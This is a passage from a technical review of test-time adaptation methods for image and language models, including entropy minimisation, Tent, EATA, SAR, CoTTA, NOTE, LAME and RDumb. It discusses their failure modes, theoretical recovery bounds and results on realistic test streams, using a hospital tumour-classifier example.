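At hospital 5, the adapted model missed every tumour. Nielen and colleagues conclude that entropy minimisation amplifies an existing bias, but at hospital 4 it almost removed the bias. The darkness example explains both results, since the boundary moves into the gap after a small shift and away from it after a large one. The two hospitals also fall on either side of the example's tipping point of 75%, though that figure depends on the shape of the clusters and the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, a share of 25.5% was enough for collapse.

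One remedy divides each input's entropy by the number of classes, $K$, times the current share of its predicted class. If the model marks 85% of patches as normal and the rest as tumour, each normal patch gets a weight of 0.59 and each tumour patch gets 3.33. In the darkness example with a shift of 3, such weights would make the boundary reverse direction and move towards the gap.

*ZeroSiam* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes collapse in terms of two shortcuts that lower entropy without improving the answers. The network can make all its outputs larger, or it can move every prediction towards one dominant class. In the darkness example, these correspond to raising $a$ and moving $t$ away from the data. When a model collapsed under Tent on images with heavy snow, Chen and colleagues saw its outputs grow rapidly and increasingly favour the same class.

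### What the guards do

EATA, a method from 2022, updates the model only on inputs that pass two filters. The first skips inputs whose predictions have entropy above a threshold, commonly 40% of the maximum. With two classes, this leaves only predictions that are at least 92% confident, so it removes the inputs on which the entropy gradient is strongest. The second skips inputs whose predictions resemble the average of those already used, which saves computation and avoids redundant updates.

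EATA also adds a penalty to stop the network from forgetting its original task:

$$\lambda\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^0)^2.$$

Here $\theta_i^0$ is the original value of parameter $i$, and the Fisher information $F_i$ measures how strongly the predictions on ordinary images depend on that parameter. Parameters with a large $F_i$ can move only a little.

The evidence for filtering by entropy is mixed. Xiao and Snoek cite EATA's finding that training on high-entropy inputs can hurt, but Press and colleagues found that Tent still worked well when they removed images based on their initial entropy. The filter also lets through confident mistakes, such as when fog causes the network to predict "geyser" with high confidence.

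SAR, which dates from 2023, addresses unstable updates. According to Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Adapt in the Wild*, the gradients of a collapsing network first become very large and then shrink to almost nothing. SAR uses an entropy threshold to exclude many of the inputs that produce large gradients. To make the network less sensitive to the rest, it looks for a flat minimum, where small changes to the parameters hardly affect the entropy:

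$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho}\;H(\theta+\epsilon).$$

The method takes a small trial step of size $\rho$ in the direction that raises entropy fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original parameters. This makes a single bad batch less likely to destabilise the network. But a network that always gives the same answer can also be at a very flat minimum, so flatness alone does not prevent collapse. The 2025 extension of SAR therefore adds a term that penalises features biased towards one class.

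DeYO tests whether a prediction depends on shape by destroying the image's structure, for example by cutting it into pieces and shuffling them, and measuring how much the prediction changes. If the model still predicts "geyser" for the shuffled image, it was probably relying on colour or texture instead of shape, and DeYO leaves the image out of the update. This could catch the confident mistakes that an entropy filter misses. The test suits images of everyday objects better than images of tissue, where texture may be legitimate evidence of a tumour.

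ZeroSiam changes the network's structure. It inserts a small linear layer between the features and the classifier, initially set to leave the features unchanged. The network then produces two predictions from the same features: $p^o$ with the extra layer and $p^r$ without it. The loss is

$$L=H(p^o)+\alpha\,D\big(p^o\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}[p^r]\big),$$

where $D$ measures the difference between the predictions and $\mathrm{sg}$ means that no gradient flows through $p^r$. The extra layer is the easiest part to change, so it tends to take the shortcuts first. This moves $p^o$ away from $p^r$, and the second term pulls it back. When Chen and colleagues fed the network more unbalanced sequences of classes, which encourage collapse, the extra layer changed faster.

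They argue that this design rules out constant answers as minima, but a constant answer can still minimise the loss. If both predictions put all their probability on the same class for every input, the entropy and the difference are both zero, which is as low as the loss can go. The protection must therefore come from the path that training takes, which their theorem describes under additional assumptions. Some methods allow for drift by periodically resetting the network to the source model.

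### How much the entropy step adds

Tent recomputes the batch statistics as well as training for confidence, so comparing it with the unadapted model overstates the effect of entropy minimisation. New statistics alone account for 92% of Tent's gain on CIFAR-10-C, based on the averages from Guha Majumdar and Saha given earlier. Wang and colleagues' figures for the heaviest distortions imply a share of 89% on CIFAR-10-C and 82% on CIFAR-100-C. On ImageNet-C the share is closer to two-thirds, if the unadapted error is the 60.8% that Schneider and colleagues measured for a ResNet-50.

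The entropy step helped most where the source model was weakest. Under the heaviest impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, accuracy was 27.1% without adaptation, 63.7% with new statistics and 67.0% with Tent. On slightly brightened images, new statistics alone did some harm and Tent did a little more, losing 1.1 points.

Guha Majumdar and Saha also varied the batch size on six of the distortions. With new statistics alone, results improved steadily as batches grew, but Tent's accuracy rose from 83.8% with 32 images to 85.1% with 128 and then fell to 84.8% with 512. Larger batches give better statistics but fewer training steps for the same number of images, and the experiment did not separate the two effects.

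Tent did not collapse when run for 256 consecutive batches without a reset while the distortions changed. Its accuracy on one type of noise rose from 74.4% on the first encounter to 76.4% on the second. This is reassuring only for short runs on balanced data, because Press and colleagues trained for much longer, up to 50,000 steps.

EATA hardly adapted at all in this study. It gained 12.25 points, and its accuracy differed from that of new statistics alone by an average of only 0.09 points. The likely cause is the filter for repeated predictions. The researchers had set it to skip any input whose predicted probabilities had a cosine similarity above 0.05 with the running average. If that average is spread evenly over $C$ classes, the similarity for a prediction $p$ is

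$$\frac{1}{\sqrt C\,\lVert p\rVert}\;\ge\;\frac1{\sqrt C}.$$

With 1,000 classes, a fully confident prediction scores 0.03 and passes. With the ten classes of CIFAR-10, even a fully confident prediction scores 0.32, so the filter rejects every input except those assigned to classes that have barely appeared so far. EATA's low rate of harm on a task like this is weak evidence that it is safe, because the method rarely updates the model. A developer can detect the problem without labels by counting how many inputs pass the filters.

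## When does a self-supervised task lower the true error?

Instead of minimizing entropy, a developer without labels can train the network on a task whose answers come from the input itself, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated. This doesn't reinforce the model's own guesses about the labels, so it avoids one cause of collapse. But it improves diagnosis only if the features that help with the invented task also help with diagnosis.

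Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) introduced this method in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*. Niu and colleagues trace much of the later work on test-time adaptation to it.

### One encoder, two heads

The network is shaped like a Y. A shared encoder turns the image into features, a main head uses them to name the object, and a second head uses them to predict whether the image has been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The developer first trains all three parts on labelled images by minimising the sum of the two losses. The procedure for each test image is then:

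1. Make a batch of randomly cropped and flipped copies of the image, and turn them by known angles.
2. Take ten small gradient steps on the rotation loss to update the encoder.
3. Classify the image with the updated encoder and the unchanged main head.
4. Restore the original encoder.

An online version takes one gradient step per image and skips the last step, so the encoder keeps what it has learned. The table shows average accuracy over the 15 distortions at their greatest strength.

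| | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 65.4% | 13.4% |
| Trained on both tasks, then fixed | 66.7% | 14.4% |
| Test-time training, restored after each image | 69.0% | 16.4% |
| Test-time training, online | 79.6% | 33.7% |

Adapting to a single image raises accuracy by about two points, and adapting over a long stream raises it far more. These streams were favourable, since each had only one type of distortion and its images came in random order. On undistorted images, both the single-image and stream versions stayed within 0.3 points of the fixed two-task network. These networks use group normalisation, so none of the gain comes from recomputing batch statistics.

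How much the error falls depends partly on the choice of task. On a set of video frames, test-time training with rotation prediction raised accuracy on dogs from 15.5% to 21.6% and on ships from 66.7% to 77.8%, but left it at 70.2% on airplanes. Many of the airplane frames had black margins on two sides, so the model could work out the angle from the margins alone. In others, a plane in an empty sky looked equally plausible at any angle. Lymph node tissue has no natural top or bottom either, so rotation prediction would be a poor choice for the tumour classifier.

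### When a step helps

Let $g_m$ be the gradient of the main loss $\ell_m$ with respect to the shared parameters $\theta$, and $g_s$ the gradient of the self-supervised loss. Suppose the main loss is $\beta$-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance moved. A step of size $\eta$ on the self-supervised task then gives

$$\ell_m(\theta-\eta g_s)\;\le\;\ell_m(\theta)-\eta\,\langle g_m,g_s\rangle+\frac{\beta\eta^2}{2}\lVert g_s\rVert^2.$$

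The middle term lowers the main loss if the inner product is positive, and for small steps it outweighs the last term. If the inner product exceeds $\epsilon>0$ and neither gradient is longer than $G$, a step of size $\eta=\epsilon/(\beta G^2)$ lowers the main loss by more than $\epsilon^2/(2\beta G^2)$. Sun and colleagues prove this theorem with the added assumption that the main loss is convex, but the argument above doesn't need that.

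For example, let the main loss be $\tfrac12(\theta_1^2+\theta_2^2)$ and start at $(2,0)$, where the loss is 2 and its gradient is $g_m=(2,0)$. If the self-supervised gradient is $g_s=(1,1)$, its inner product with $g_m$ is 2, and the main loss after a self-supervised gradient step of size $\eta$ is $2-2\eta+\eta^2$. A step size of 1 halves the loss, but a step size of 3 raises it to 5. If $g_s=(-1,1)$, the inner product is −2 and a step of any size raises the loss.

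The condition is harder to use than it looks, because $g_m$ depends on the unknown label. For a two-class model with log-odds $z$ and tumour probability $p$, the gradient of the cross-entropy is $(p-y)\nabla z$, where $y$ is 1 for tumour and 0 for healthy tissue. Therefore

$$\langle g_m,g_s\rangle=(p-y)\,\langle\nabla z,g_s\rangle.$$

The factor $p-y$ is negative for tumour and positive for healthy tissue. A small step that helps if the patch contains tumour therefore harms if it doesn't, and vice versa. In this case the theorem implies little more than that a step helps if it moves the prediction towards the right answer.

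There is nevertheless evidence that some self-supervised tasks tend to move predictions the right way. Sun and colleagues used the labels of 75 distorted test sets to compute the average inner product between the gradients of the main and self-supervised losses on each set, and compared it with the gain from test-time training. The correlation was 0.93 for the standard version and 0.89 for the online one. So gradient alignment tracks the gain even in a deep network after several steps, but it can't be measured without labels.

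### Reconstructing hidden patches

In *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders*, Gandelsman, Sun and colleagues (2022) call the gradient explanation "intuitive but shallow" because it doesn't identify which tasks have the right gradients. They propose reconstruction. A masked autoencoder hides 75% of an image's patches, encodes the rest, and predicts the missing pixels from the encoded features. Neighbouring parts of an image are related whatever its orientation, so reconstruction suits a wider range of images than rotation prediction does. On objects photographed from above, training on rotation prediction lowered accuracy, while reconstruction still raised it.

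One method starts with an encoder trained only on reconstruction, freezes it, and trains a main head on its features. Training the encoder and head together for recognition is more common but works poorly here. The encoder would learn features useful only for recognition, and training it on reconstruction at test time would then damage the features the head relies on.

The system takes 20 gradient steps on each test image, each using 128 random maskings of the image, and then restores the original weights. At the highest severity of ImageNet-C, average accuracy rose from 32.1% to 43.3%, and accuracy improved on every type of distortion. Accuracy also rose from 31.3% to 38.9% on ImageNet-R and from 15.3% to 21.3% on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that are hard for standard models. On school portraits from different decades, the gains were only 0.2 to 1.2 points. Treating each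 image separately requires much more computation per image, but it prevents the order of the images and the label frequencies from affecting the system's answers.

The effect of taking more steps also depended on the optimiser. With plain stochastic gradient descent, more steps kept improving accuracy. Too many steps lowered it with AdamW, the optimiser used to pretrain the autoencoder, and a developer without labels wouldn't know when to stop.

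Gandelsman and colleagues also prove that reconstruction can help in a linear model. The label depends only on the direction in which the training inputs vary most, and an unknown rotation or reflection then corrupts the test input $\tilde x$. The model mixes the training covariance $\Sigma$ with the single test input,

$$M(\lambda)=(1-\lambda)\,\Sigma+\lambda\,\tilde x\tilde x^{\top},$$

and predicts from the leading direction of $M(\lambda)$. With $\lambda=0$ it ignores the corruption, and with $\lambda=1$ it relies on a single noisy example. The theorem says that some $\lambda$ above zero has a lower expected error than $\lambda=0$, though not how to find it. It also assumes the alignment that it was meant to explain, since the label depends on exactly the direction that a linear autoencoder preserves best.

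### Models that train while they read

In language modelling, predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) can be both the self-supervised task and the main task. A model can therefore train on a long document while processing it and use what it has learned to predict the rest.

*Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) distinguishes slow weights, which stay fixed after training, from fast weights, which change with every document. In the basic design, a layer turns token $i$ into a key $k_i$, a value $v_i$ and a query $q_i$. It updates its fast weights $W$ so that the key predicts the value, and then applies them to the query:

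$$W_i=W_{i-1}-\eta\,\nabla_W L\big(f_{W_{i-1}}(k_i),v_i\big),\qquad o_i=f_{W_i}(q_i).$$

Ordinary attention stores the key and value of every earlier token and searches through all of them for each new token. The fast weights take up the same space however long the document is.

The result depends on what the value contains. Early designs derived it from the current token, so the layer learned to reconstruct what it had just read. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows why this may not help prediction. Suppose a document contains "Ward 7", and "Ward" appears again later. Linking "Ward" to the next token helps to predict "7", but linking it to itself does little. In the paper's model, the next-token target raises the score of the right token by at least $\eta c^2a$, while reconstruction changes it by at most $\eta ea$. Here $a$ measures how closely the two appearances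 of "Ward" match, $c^2$ is the smallest squared length of a token's vector, and $e$ is the largest overlap between the vectors of different tokens. If $c^2=1$ and $e=0.01$, the next-token target has at least 100 times the effect of reconstruction. The proof assumes that unrelated tokens contribute nothing on average.

Feng and colleagues applied this to an existing four-billion-parameter model by updating one matrix in some of its layers. They report better performance on contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. Other work has also moved from reconstruction towards prediction. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) uses the network's internal state at the next position as the target, and *Forget, Anticipate and Adapt* (2026) trains a video model to predict the next frame instead of filling in the current one. *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026) changes the memory instead, giving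 all layers one shared set of fast weights.

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* describes a more direct approach, which trains on the ordinary next-token loss at the network's output. The model takes one gradient step per thousand tokens, changing only some layers in the last quarter of the network. Attention covers only the most recent 8,000 tokens. The researchers also prepare the model for these updates. With $\ell_t(W)$ as the loss on token $t$, they choose the starting weights $W_0$ to minimise

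$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(W_{t-1})\qquad\text{instead of}\qquad\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(W_0).$$

The first expression measures the loss after the updates, and the second does not account for them. In a small network without attention, updating the weights at test time barely helped when they had been trained the ordinary way. When the weights had been trained to work well after updates, the network performed nearly as well as one with full attention.

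At three billion parameters and 128,000 tokens of context, the method had a lower average loss than full attention and processed the text 2.7 times as fast. Training was 3.4 times slower at 8,000 tokens but 1.2 times faster at 128,000. Adaptation does not account for all of the lower loss, because the method already had a lower loss on the first thousand tokens, before any update. The researchers attribute this early advantage to the starting weights, which only have to suit the beginning of a document because later updates adapt them to the rest.

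The method found a pass-key hidden in 128,000 tokens only 6% of the time, compared with 99% for full attention. The attention window covers about 6% of a text that long, so the weight updates apparently preserved none of the keys outside it. This kind of training discards details that don't help predict the surrounding text. So even when the proxy loss and the training loss are identical, they may not match what a user wants.

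### How long recovery takes

The gradient theorem covers one step. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, study how many steps a model needs to recover after a shift. Let $\ell(\theta)$ be the expected true loss in the new environment and $\psi(\theta)$ the expected proxy loss, which may be entropy, rotation or reconstruction. They assume that near the source model

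$$\langle\nabla\psi(\theta),\nabla\ell(\theta)\rangle\;\ge\;\alpha\,\lVert\nabla\ell(\theta)\rVert^2-\zeta.$$

The alignment strength $\alpha>0$ measures how strongly the proxy gradient points in the useful direction, and the misalignment $\zeta\ge0$ measures how far it may deviate. If the proxy gradient is always half the true gradient, then $\alpha=0.5$ and $\zeta=0$.

Recovery complexity, $\tau$, is the number of batches after a shift until the excess loss is at most $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, at that batch and every later one. For a perfectly aligned proxy ($\zeta=0$) and a fixed $\delta$, the bounds are

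$$\Omega\!\left(\frac{C}{B\alpha^2\epsilon}\right)\;\le\;\tau\;\le\;O\!\left(\frac{C}{B\alpha^2\epsilon}\,\log\frac{\Delta+\epsilon}{\epsilon}\right),$$

where $B$ is the batch size, $C$ is a penalty for correlated inputs and $\Delta$ bounds the size of the shift. The symbols $\Omega$ and $O$ mean "up to a constant factor". The lower bound holds for any method that receives only noisy proxy gradients, and simple gradient descent achieves the upper one.

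The number of steps needed to recover depends on the square of the alignment $\alpha$ because alignment affects both the progress made per step and how large the steps can be. Each step of size $\eta$ closes a share of the gap proportional to $\eta\alpha$. Gradient noise leaves a residual error proportional to $\eta C/(B\alpha)$, so keeping that error below $\epsilon$ requires a step size at most proportional to $\alpha B\epsilon/C$. At that step size, the number of steps is proportional to $1/(\eta\alpha)$, or $C/(B\alpha^2\epsilon)$, so it quadruples when the alignment is halved and doubles when the batch size $B$ is halved.

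A simulation with one parameter and batches of 16 followed this rule closely:

| Alignment strength | Batches needed to recover |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 19 |
| 0.1 | 77 |
| 0.05 | 322 |

If the environment changed every 1,000 batches, then at an alignment of 0.1 the model would spend about 8% of its time recovering, and at 0.05 it would spend 32%. The simulation satisfies the theory's assumptions by design, so it can check the algebra but not whether real networks behave this way.

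### The error that waiting cannot remove

More time helps the model reach the minimum of the proxy loss, but that may not be the minimum of the true loss. At the proxy's minimum $\nabla\psi=0$, so the alignment condition gives $\lVert\nabla\ell\rVert^2\le\zeta/\alpha$. Zhou and colleagues also assume that the true loss satisfies $\lVert\nabla\ell\rVert^2\ge2\mu(\ell-\ell_{\min})$ for some $\mu>0$, which rules out flat regions where the loss is still high. Together these give

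$$\ell-\ell_{\min}\;\le\;\frac{\zeta}{2\alpha\mu}.$$

This is the most that a misaligned proxy can raise the true loss once the model has settled. For example, let the true loss be $\tfrac12\theta^2$ and the proxy gradient $0.2\,\theta+0.1$. Training on the proxy ends at $\theta=-0.5$, where the true loss is 0.125. A model that started at the best value, $\theta=0$, would get worse and not recover, however many inputs it received.

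The same term, $\zeta/(2\alpha\mu)$, appears in the upper bound on the excess loss during recovery, and neither more batches nor larger ones reduce it. Zhou and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can guarantee recovery when misalignment is too large for the chosen $\epsilon$ and $\delta$. Their lower bound doesn't prove this. With misalignment it becomes

$$\tau\;\ge\;\Omega\!\left(\frac{C}{B\,\alpha\,\big(\sqrt{\zeta+2\alpha\epsilon}+\sqrt{\zeta}\,\big)^2}\right),$$

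which stays finite even as $\epsilon$ approaches zero.

### The cost of correlated inputs

Neighbouring patches from one slide tell the developer less than the same number of patches from different patients. The theory describes this with a rate $r$ between 0 and 1. Knowing the past may change the probability of an event $i$ steps ahead by at most $r^i$. Summing the resulting correlations between gradients gives the penalty

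$$C=1+\frac{4\sqrt r}{1-\sqrt r}.$$

With $r=0.25$, $\sqrt r$ is 0.5 and $C$ is 5, so a batch of 100 inputs is equivalent to 20 independent ones. With $r=0.81$, $C$ is 37 and the same batch is equivalent to fewer than three. These are worst cases because the formula comes from an upper bound on the noise.

According to this formula, correlation slows recovery but doesn't reverse it. Experiments with Tent, which trains the model to make confident predictions, gave a different result. Zhou and colleagues used the true labels to measure how closely the entropy gradient aligned with the cross-entropy gradient, first on ordinary streams and then on streams with increasing temporal correlation.

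| Stream | Measured alignment | Change in accuracy (points) | Distortions improved, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 0.066 | +23.0 | 15 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 0.705 | +14.1 | 15 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.171 | +14.7 | 15 |
| ImageNet-C, weak correlation | 0.157 | +13.7 | 15 |
| ImageNet-C, stronger correlation | 0.090 | +3.6 | 12 |
| ImageNet-C, strongest correlation | −0.028 | −12.7 | 0 |

Alignment was positive wherever Tent helped on average, and negative where Tent collapsed. But the size of the alignment doesn't predict the gain across datasets. CIFAR-10-C had the lowest alignment of the three benchmarks and the largest gain. One likely reason is that most of Tent's gain on the CIFAR benchmarks comes from recomputed batch statistics, which this measure of alignment leaves out.

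The theory also doesn't predict that correlation changes the alignment, because it treats $\alpha$ as fixed and attributes the whole effect to $C$. A plausible explanation is that correlated streams usually group images of the same class, which distorts Tent's batch statistics, and the entropy step then reinforces the distortion. If so, the order of the inputs changes the proxy loss as well as the noise in its gradient.

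### How far the bounds apply

The analysis assumes that the proxy loss is strongly convex near the source model, meaning it curves upwards in every direction. Entropy breaks this assumption because, for a single two-class prediction, it curves downwards around 50% confidence. The analysis also assumes that the adapting model stays near the source model, which excludes the long drift that Press and colleagues observed before collapse. The bounds are therefore better evidence of how recovery time scales than of whether a particular network will recover.

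The definition of recovery is also weak. Zhou and colleagues measure excess loss against the nearby parameters that minimise the proxy, rather than those that minimise the true loss. In the example above, the model counts as fully recovered at $\theta=-0.5$, even though it was better before it adapted. A hospital would want to know whether the adapted model is better than the source model, and the theory doesn't guarantee that it is.

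The lower bound covers only methods that learn from noisy proxy gradients. A method that uses the inputs differently could recover faster. The confusion-matrix correction for label shift, for instance, takes no gradient steps.

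## Do the gains survive realistic test streams?

Most of the results so far come from favourable test streams. Researchers shuffled the images so that every batch contained a mix of classes, used large batches, applied one distortion at a time, and paused the stream while the model adapted. A hospital's stream can differ in all of these ways. Patches from one slide arrive together, the hospital replaces its scanners, and some slides contain types of tissue that were not in the training data.

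### Batches dominated by one class

In the darkness example, healthy patches average 2, tumour patches average 6 and the best boundary is 4. Suppose nothing has changed at the hospital, but every patch in the next batch contains tumour and comes from a single slide. A method that recentres each batch on its own average moves the boundary to 6, the middle of the tumour cluster. It then marks half of these patches as healthy, while the unadapted classifier would miss only 2.3% of them. More patches from the same slide would not help, because their average would also be 6.

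Entropy minimisation does further harm over several batches. *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation* (Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues, 2022) describes a stream whose first two batches contain only one class. Making the model more confident on these batches pushes the decision boundary away from that class and past the other, so when inputs from the other class arrive, the model assigns them to the first. Entropy keeps falling throughout, so tracking it would not reveal the problem.

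In *NOTE*, Gong, Jeong and colleagues (2022) measured the damage by presenting the same distorted images in different orders. In their correlated CIFAR-10-C stream, images of the same class tended to arrive together, and they sorted the ImageNet-C images by class. The table shows error rates, including those of NOTE and LAME, two methods designed for such streams.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, shuffled | CIFAR-10-C, correlated | ImageNet-C, shuffled | ImageNet-C, sorted |
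|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 42.3% | 42.3% | 86.1% | 86.1% |
| New batch statistics | 21.6% | 73.4% | 76.0% | 96.9% |
| Tent | 18.8% | 76.4% | 76.0% | 96.9% |
| LAME | 44.1% | 36.2% | 86.3% | 82.7% |
| NOTE | 20.1% | 21.1% | 70.3% | 80.6% |

Recomputing the normalisation statistics halved the error on shuffled CIFAR-10-C images but raised it by 31 points on correlated ones. Tent's entropy step added only three more points, so most of the increase came from the normalisation.

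Streams in their natural order caused similar problems. Tent raised the error from 50.2% without adaptation to 56.0% on smartphone recordings of people's daily activities, and from 12.3% to 39.6% on driving scenes with artificial rain. NOTE's errors were 45.4% and 10.9%, both lower than without adaptation, though the second difference is smaller than the variation between runs.

### Normalising each input and balancing the memory

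NOTE changes both the normalisation and the data used for updates. Its normalisation layer uses the stored statistics unless a single image differs from them by more than chance would explain. Suppose a channel has stored mean $\bar\mu$ and standard deviation $\bar\sigma$, and the image's average over $L$ positions is $\tilde\mu$. If the positions were independent, this average would have a standard error of $\bar\sigma/\sqrt L$. The layer ignores differences between $\tilde\mu$ and $\bar\mu$ of up to four standard errors and corrects only for the excess.

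For example, suppose the stored mean is 4, the standard deviation is 2 and there are 64 positions. The standard error is then 0.25, so the layer tolerates a difference of 1. If an image averages 4.6, the layer uses the stored mean of 4. If it averages 7, the layer uses 6. The layer adjusts the variance similarly. The calculation uses only one image, so the rest of the batch cannot affect it.

NOTE also keeps a memory of 64 inputs with their predicted labels. Once the memory is full, a new input replaces a random one from the memory's most common predicted class. If the new input is also predicted to be in that class, the replacement happens only some of the time, and less often as the stream goes on. After every 64 new inputs, NOTE uses the memory instead of the latest batch to update its running statistics and take an entropy step.

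At the fourth hospital, a balanced memory could also stop a change in tumour frequency from distorting the statistics, because the source model's training data was also balanced. But this works only if the predicted labels are mostly right. If a darker scanner causes the classifier to label healthy tissue as tumour, healthy patches will fill much of the tumour half of the memory.

The new normalisation layer alone lowered the error on correlated CIFAR-10-C from 42.3% to 24.6%, and adding the memory lowered it to 21.1%. Most of NOTE's gain comes from the layer, which Gong and colleagues built into the network before training it, so a developer with an already trained model cannot get the same benefit by adding only the memory.

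### Correcting the answers instead of the weights

Boudiaf and colleagues leave the network unchanged and correct only its answers. Their method, LAME, gives similar inputs in a batch similar labels without moving far from the original predictions. Let $q_{ik}$ be the model's probability of class $k$ for input $i$, $z_{ik}$ the corrected probability, and $w_{ij}$ the similarity between the features of inputs $i$ and $j$. LAME starts from the model's predictions and repeats the update

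$$z_{ik}\;\propto\;q_{ik}\,\exp\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}\,z_{jk}\Big)$$

until the answers settle.

Suppose the model gives a patch a 40% chance of tumour, and two similar patches each have a 90% chance. If both similarities are 0.5 and all others are zero, the sum is 0.9 for tumour and 0.1 for healthy tissue. The update multiplies the odds of tumour by $e^{0.8}\approx2.2$, which raises the probability from 40% to about 60%.

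This helps when neighbouring inputs share a label. LAME raised accuracy by an average of 6.7 percentage points on correlated streams, but brought no gain on shuffled images with ordinary distortions. In a shuffled batch of 64 ImageNet pictures, most pictures are the only one of their class, so finding similar pictures and making their predictions agree helps little. At the hospital, LAME might correct isolated mistakes on a slide that is mostly tumour. It might also mislabel a small tumour as healthy when healthy tissue surrounds it, if the network represents the two similarly.

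Because LAME stores nothing between batches, its mistakes cannot accumulate. It was also less sensitive to the choice of model. Boudiaf and colleagues tuned each method's settings on one ResNet-50, then applied them to another ResNet-50 that had been trained slightly differently. On the second model, accuracy over seven test scenarios averaged 53.4% without adaptation, 57.7% with LAME and 28.5% with Tent.

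### Environments that keep changing

Even a well-mixed stream can harm a model that keeps learning while the environment changes. In *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022) presented the 15 distortions of CIFAR-100-C one after another without resetting the model. Tent's error rate rose from 37.2% on the first distortion to 90.4% on the last. With recomputed statistics alone, the rates were 42.1% and 41.2%. Wang and colleagues attribute the increase to the model training on its own mistakes and gradually overwriting what it learned from labelled data.

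Their method, CoTTA, uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. For each batch it takes these steps:

1. The teacher labels the batch. If the source model has low confidence, the teacher averages its predictions over several randomly altered copies of the images (32 in the CIFAR experiments).
2. The student trains on these labels, updating all its weights.
3. The teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's, so they form a running average of past students.
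4. Each of the student's weights returns to its source value with a small probability, 1% in these experiments.

On the CIFAR-100-C stream, CoTTA's error averaged 32.5%, compared with 35.4% for new statistics alone and 60.9% for Tent. On CIFAR-10-C, the averaged teacher lowered the error from Tent's 20.7% to 18.3%. Adding the altered copies then lowered it to 17.4%, and restoring weights to 16.2%.

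CoTTA was also stable on road scenes that cycled ten times through fog, night, rain and snow. On the night scenes, its object outlines had a 41.2% overlap with the correct ones in the first round and 41.0% in the last. Tent's overlap fell from 40.2% to 29.8%, while the unadapted model's stayed at 40.3%.

### Starting again every 1,000 steps

These streams were too short to reveal some failures. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built streams of 7.5 million ImageNet images, ten times as long as the previous standard. Each distortion gradually changes into the next, while the difficulty for an unadapted ResNet-50 stays roughly constant. The table gives average accuracy at three levels of difficulty.

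| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| New batch statistics | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

RDumb uses EATA's filtered entropy loss but omits its penalty for forgetting. It resets the adapted weights to their original values every 1,000 steps, or every 64,000 images with batches of 64. The method works because accuracy rises quickly after a reset and declines more slowly. On distortions set aside for tuning, accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images, so the model spends only a small part of each cycle adapting again.

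Press and colleagues needed labelled images to choose the reset interval, but the exact choice mattered little. Accuracy on the tuning stream was 46.0% with resets every 500 steps, 46.7% with 1,000 and 46.4% with 2,000. The comparison with EATA is less clear because they changed the data behind its penalty. EATA normally uses ordinary images to identify important weights, but they used the first 2,000 images of the distorted stream, reasoning that a deployed method should not need the original data.

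In these tests, CoTTA reset 0.1% of its weights to their source values at each step, so each weight was reset once every 1,000 steps on average. Yet CoTTA ended up far below RDumb. One plausible reason is that RDumb's full reset restores a working network, while CoTTA's partial resets place a few original weights among many that have drifted, though the two methods also use different losses.

Tent can survive long streams. Press and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10-C for 100 million images without collapse. Recomputing the statistics for each batch also outperformed the unadapted model at every level of difficulty, since this method carries no weight changes from one batch to the next.

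### Confidence without the right classes

Press and colleagues also reproduced the rise and fall in accuracy in a model with two inputs and two equally common classes. The classifier consists of batch normalisation followed by a linear layer without a constant term, and Tent can change only the two normalisation scales. The shift rotates the data slightly and adds noise, mostly at right angles to the direction that separates the classes.

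When this noise has a variance of 4, entropy minimisation finds a direction that separates the classes well and stays there. When the variance is 25, it finds a good direction at first, so accuracy rises, but then continues towards the direction of the noise. The points are more spread out along that direction, so more of them lie far from the boundary and the predictions become more confident. But the noise carries no information about the class, so accuracy falls.

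With centred data and no constant term, the toy model that fails this way still divides its answers about equally between the classes, unlike a model that collapses to a single answer. A hospital that watched only for a sudden excess of tumour predictions would miss this failure.

The weights also keep growing in the toy model, because larger weights produce larger, more confident outputs. Press and colleagues found the same growth in a ResNet-50, but it became obvious only well after accuracy had fallen. They conclude that penalising changes to the weights is not enough to prevent the failure.

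### Unknown classes and planted inputs

Some test inputs belong to none of the classes the model was trained on. Suppose a classifier trained to distinguish two cancer types receives a tissue patch showing a third. Minimising entropy trains it to be more confident in one of the two wrong answers, and the update also affects its predictions for later patches. The unfamiliar tissue also changes the batch statistics, which can alter predictions for familiar patches in the same batch.

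Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, tested four methods, including SAR, on distorted images mixed with images from unknown classes. Some of the unknown images were related to the known classes, such as garlic bread for a model trained to recognise hot dogs, and others were textures such as cracked mud. The methods struggled to classify known classes accurately while also detecting unknown ones. Some unknown images also passed the methods' filters and were used to update the model.

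Li and Shelhamer propose replacing the usual softmax output, whose probabilities must add up to 1, with a separate yes-or-no probability for each class. If a network gives two classes scores of −2 and −4, softmax assigns the first a probability of 88%. Separate probabilities for the two classes would be 12% and 2%, which allows the answer "neither". They use this method as a baseline for studying the trade-off between recognising known classes and rejecting unknown ones.

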